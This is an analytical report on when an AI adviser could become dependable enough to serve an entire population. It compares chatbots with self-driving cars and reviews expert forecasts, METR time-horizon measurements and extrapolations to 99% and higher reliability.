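A chatbot that answers 98% of questions correctly can open to the public because the user still decides what to do, whereas a car that handled 98% of its journey correctly would crash on its first day without a driver. An adviser can also say "I don't know" with little harm, while a car in the middle of a junction has to do something. These differences suggest that an adviser can reach the public much sooner than a robotaxi could, as chatbots have.

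The same differences make it harder to find out whether the adviser is dependable. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and usually a report, so Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers. Nobody keeps a similar count of bad advice from people or machines. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that giving a house to a sister is tax-free, the tax bill may arrive more than a year later, and the operator may never hear about it. Cruise lost its permits within weeks of one accident, but Babylon's symptom checker stayed in use for years while doctors and the company argued over whether it worked.

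An operator could still copy two of Waymo's methods. Waymo put trained drivers in its cars for years and recorded when they had to take over. An advice service could have human advisers review draft answers and record every correction before it lets the system answer alone. Waymo also opened one area at a time. The service could likewise start with the subject where official sources make errors easiest to detect, then add others one by one. General chatbots launched on every subject at once, so their operators have to look for failures among answers that people are already using.

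The record of automated cars is more relevant when an adviser acts for its users, as South Korea's planned agents will. An agent that submitted benefit applications with a 98% success rate would get 20,000 of every million wrong.

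## Forecasts of when such systems will mature

The main forecasts of AI progress give no date for a dependable adviser that serves a whole population. Forecasters have estimated when AI will outperform professionals, how long a software task it will be able to complete, when AI companies could do without human programmers, and how much people will use AI. All of these are relevant, but none is enough to show that an adviser would be dependable. A system could outperform most accountants and still make serious mistakes too often to advise 52 million people. Millions of people could also use a chatbot every day without anyone knowing how often it misleads them.

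Most capability forecasts estimate when the first system anywhere will be able to do a given task. That system will usually be a company's most expensive model, so a free public service will probably reach the same level later.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects numerical forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies.

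In the panel's first report, from November 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The public's median forecast was 10%. The median expert also expected 15% of adults to use AI every day for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6%, and 30% to do so by 2040. The companionship figure is closer to personal advice, since people who tell a chatbot about a troubled marriage often ask what to do about it. But these are all forecasts of use, so they don't show how good the advice will be.

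The institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, and the average answer for the rapid one was 23%. That figure, the report's best-known, is easy to mistake for the scenario's probability, which is how the report first presented it.

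An expert who was certain that 23 out of 100 panellists would choose the rapid scenario would have answered 23%, despite seeing no chance of a majority choosing it. Another expert could have given the same answer after seeing a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody would choose that scenario, and otherwise expecting nobody to. The survey results do not distinguish between these two views. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out. One of the report's authors still defends the question because it lets the institute reward accurate answers on a matter with no objective measure.

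The "slow" scenario is more relevant to an adviser. Even in that scenario, by the end of 2030 AI can do well-defined tasks of up to an hour as well as a competent human assistant, and can resolve most complaints to a company's customer service. The institute told panellists to count an ability only if AI had it at a reasonable cost and was typically about as reliable as human professionals. Lucy's question about her heating payment would take a human adviser less than an hour, so AI could probably answer it in all three scenarios. However, the scenarios leave out adoption, and resolving most complaints is far less demanding than resolving all but one in 10,000.

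Some readers thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the slowest option. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. When a critic checked in late 2025, forecasters on Metaculus did not expect this until mid-2032. But some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. When people disagree this much about what AI can do now, the same answer can reflect quite different expectations.

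### Expert dates for AGI

In the panel's eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report, defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

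The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast among experts is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date does not account for the 20% chance that it will not happen this century. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, although this estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

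This definition is in some ways too strict for an adviser, since a system could give excellent advice on benefits, illness and debt without being able to design a bridge or edit a film. It is also too lenient in other ways. A system could meet it while failing at up to a tenth of an adviser's tasks, and one that does better than a good professional on most cases could still make rare, dangerous mistakes. The cost limit is also far too high for a free service. If a human adviser costs $30 an hour, the definition allows AGI to cost $150 an hour. At that price, South Korea's planned $18 a year for each daily user would buy about seven minutes a year.

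Expert forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the AI Impacts project surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could do every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The 69-year gap surprised AI Impacts, because an occupation is arguably just a set of tasks and the project had told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

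One possible explanation is that people see a job as more than its tasks, because someone must also notice what needs doing and take responsibility for the result. A forecaster might treat "explain the £35,000 rule" as a task and "be Lucy's adviser" as an occupation, and so give dates decades apart for much the same system.

LEAP's most relevant question for advisers was whether AI will make Americans better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among experts, 58.3% expected improvement, compared with 36.9% of the public, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse. Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as better. Someone who always follows a good adviser's recommendations may make better decisions while becoming less able to decide without help. Experts and the public agreed much more about relationships. About two-thirds of each group expected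 people to become worse at forming meaningful ones.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate. If a model has an 80% horizon of three hours, METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The model may need only a fraction of that time.

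METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR uses more than one hundred tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take when they succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

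*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the 50% horizon from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its task set only a month before, but few of the tasks were too hard for the newest models.

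In May 2026, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

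METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months, and *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that horizons grow about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. That paper predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, a training method, will already take up a large share of computing spending and can no longer expand as fast.

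### From 80% to 99%

An 80% success rate is no use for a public adviser, but METR does not report a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A rough estimate is possible if the model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then

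success rate = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate per minute. The success rate is 80% when λt = 0.223 and 99% when λt = 0.01005. The 99% horizon is therefore about 1/22 of the 80% horizon, whatever the value of λ. For Mythos Preview, 3 hours and 6 minutes shrinks to about 8 minutes.

The horizon has to double 4.5 times to grow 22-fold. Models would therefore reach 99% success on tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes about 18 months after May 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or 31 months if it returns to doubling every seven months.

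Most requests for advice take much less than three hours to answer. The table starts from the Mythos Preview result, on the assumption that a human adviser needs 30 minutes for a case like Lucy's.

| Success rate | Estimated horizon, May 2026 | Doublings to reach 30 minutes | Date, doubling every 4 months | Date, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 minutes | 1.8 | End of 2026 | Mid-2027 |
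| 99.9% | 50 seconds | 5.2 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 99.99% | 5 seconds | 8.5 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 99.999% | Half a second | 11.8 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2033 |

The last three rows cover the range of reliability that the Princeton researchers thought necessary for agents acting alone in high-stakes settings. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes another 3.3 doublings, which adds 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one.

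These dates assume that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, which does not fit how models fail. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the assumption held, tasks of similar length would all have had similar success rates. The real 99% horizon could be shorter than eight minutes if a model can never do some short tasks.

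METR's own S-shaped curve also gives a different answer. If a model's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, instead of the 3.1 times that a constant failure rate implies, extending the curve would put the 99% horizon at about 1/41 of the 80% horizon, or four and a half minutes for Mythos Preview. That adds only about one doubling. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

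The lower rows are less trustworthy. At one failure in 10,000, many of the remaining errors might have little to do with the length of the task. They could come from an outdated government page, an income misheard on a call or a fact the user never mentioned, and a longer time horizon will not necessarily make them rarer. The table is better for estimating how much extra time each improvement in reliability might take than for predicting the year when an adviser will be ready.

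### Why software may be a poor guide to advice

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR's researchers acknowledge most of the problems with the tasks. Every task can be scored automatically, none requires dealing with another person or agent, and few involve severe consequences for a mistake. An adviser, by contrast, has to get the facts from someone who may not know which ones matter, and an owner who gives a house to a sister on bad advice may be unable to undo it.

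METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The growth rate for software is therefore a safer guide to advice than the current software horizon. If the horizon for advice were a tenth of the software horizon, every date in the table would be 13 or 23 months later.

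Progress may also be slower on advice that depends on judgement. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check whether the model succeeded, as in mathematics and coding. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer could check whether Lucy owes the winter fuel charge, but not whether she should persuade her husband to move to a smaller house. An adviser could therefore become dependable on questions about benefits years before it can give dependable advice about marriage.

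Data from work inside AI companies suggest that models can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than METR's results indicate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 on how often their models succeed at tasks employees give them. He finds that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human about 16 minutes, and Google's at tasks that take nine minutes. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

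Part of the difference comes from who is timed. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while a company's own staff already know the project and might do the same work up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three to four times. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations had predicted.

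If advice is more like this work than like METR's tasks, the dates would be even later. By the same formula, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes implies a 99% horizon of about 43 seconds. If the horizon doubles every four months from October 2026, models would reach 99% on a 30-minute case in the summer of 2028 rather than at the end of 2026. Slower growth would delay this further.

There is no exact equivalent for advice, and AI research may be harder than explaining a pension rule. But even the best models still fall short in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities.

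### The AI Futures Project's shorter timelines

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress than LEAP's experts do. It forecasts when AI will become an "Automated Coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

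Later in 2026 the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It does not depend on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would make human programmers unnecessary. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. By these estimates, the gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

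These inputs are uncertain. The growth rate is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI sped up their own work. One METR study found that AI made programmers only 4% to 20% faster, though METR thought this was too low. One of the group's three forecasters gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All three assumed that AI development would go as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down.

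By mid-2026 the group also judged that progress was 70–90% as fast as in its original scenario, *AI 2027*. A pace of 75% would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. In November, Kokotajlo said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, now seemed likely in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

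Much of the new alarm came from METR's finding that month that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (the estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because AI was helping with the research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the finding surprised even METR's staff, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had METR redact the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

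The forecasts range from 2028 to the 2050s partly because they define the milestone differently. An Automated Coder would replace one kind of worker at a few companies that are keen to use it, while LEAP's AGI would have to outperform good professionals in every desk job. The forecasters also disagree about what would happen after coding is automated. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to improve AI at everything else soon afterwards, presumably including giving advice.

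If the forecast is right, models with the knowledge and judgement of an excellent adviser could exist before 2030. Automated programmers could also build much of the service around them very quickly, but they could do much less to speed up the discovery of mistakes, which can take more than a year.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. When LEAP's eighth round began, the longest 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that the record would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

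The same experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Doubling every four months would have taken the horizon from 3.1 hours in May to eight in about October 2026. Naam's comparison implies that extrapolations had reached almost nine hours by then. Although that figure is not a measurement, it suggests that the experts' date is several years late for this kind of test.

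An earlier round of forecasts had a similar result. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and the leading models before it had solved three between them. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached the score predicted for 2030 about five years early.

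The most striking miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of very hard mathematical problems. In LEAP's first report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter no more than 30%. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026.

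The timing of the proof is better evidence about the forecast than the proof itself, which doesn't show that the forecast was bad because the panel gave it a 60% chance by 2040. Assuming a constant yearly chance, that forecast implied only about an 8% chance of a proof by November 2026. One surprise could be luck, but together with the programming results, it suggests that the panel underestimated how fast progress would be.

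Experts have revised their views only slightly since 2025. LEAP asks panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, before the Riemann proof, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who answered both times.

People who follow AI closely have done better with short-term forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. Half of the respondents expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

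| What people forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
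| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Forecasters who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. How well people predict next year's test scores therefore does not show whose long-term dates to believe. People can agree about the scores but disagree about how much they matter outside the test.

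### Has adoption also outrun the forecasts?

The revenue forecast was too low, and it was further off than any of the test forecasts in the table. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold. By this measure, people and companies took up AI faster than even enthusiasts had expected.

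Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, since it can grow when existing customers use more expensive tools. It also doesn't measure whether anyone got good advice. The forecast for public concern was too high, so not every social effect of AI has happened sooner than forecast.

LEAP's adoption forecasts for 2030 have not yet been resolved. AI's share of work hours would have to grow by about 28% a year to rise from 4.1% in late 2024 to 18% by the end of 2030. That is slow compared with the growth in revenue, although revenue is not capped as working hours are. If these forecasts also prove too low, more people will depend on AI advice by 2030 than experts expected, whether or not it is reliable by then.

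Forecasts of dependable operation have instead been too optimistic, as Sergey Brin's and Elon Musk's were for self-driving cars. Both men had products to promote and most of LEAP's panellists do not, so the contrast partly reflects who was forecasting. Still, the fact that high test scores and large revenues arrived earlier than forecast does not mean that a dependable adviser will too.

### A direct forecast

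A useful question for a forecasting panel would include a country, a deadline and an error rate. For example, by the end of 2030, will any country of at least ten million people have an AI adviser that is open to every adult, covers health, money, law and public services, and makes serious errors in fewer than one in 10,000 answers? Independent reviewers would have to confirm the error rate by checking about 30,000 answers from real conversations.

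Forecasters could then estimate separately whether a good enough model will exist, whether somebody will offer it to everyone, and whether anyone will carry out and publish the review. If the chances were 80%, 90% and 30% (invented figures, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened), the chance of all three would be about 22%. Raising the first figure to 100% would increase that only to 27%, while doubling the last would increase it to 43%. The published timelines for AGI, time horizons and automated programmers almost entirely concern the first step.
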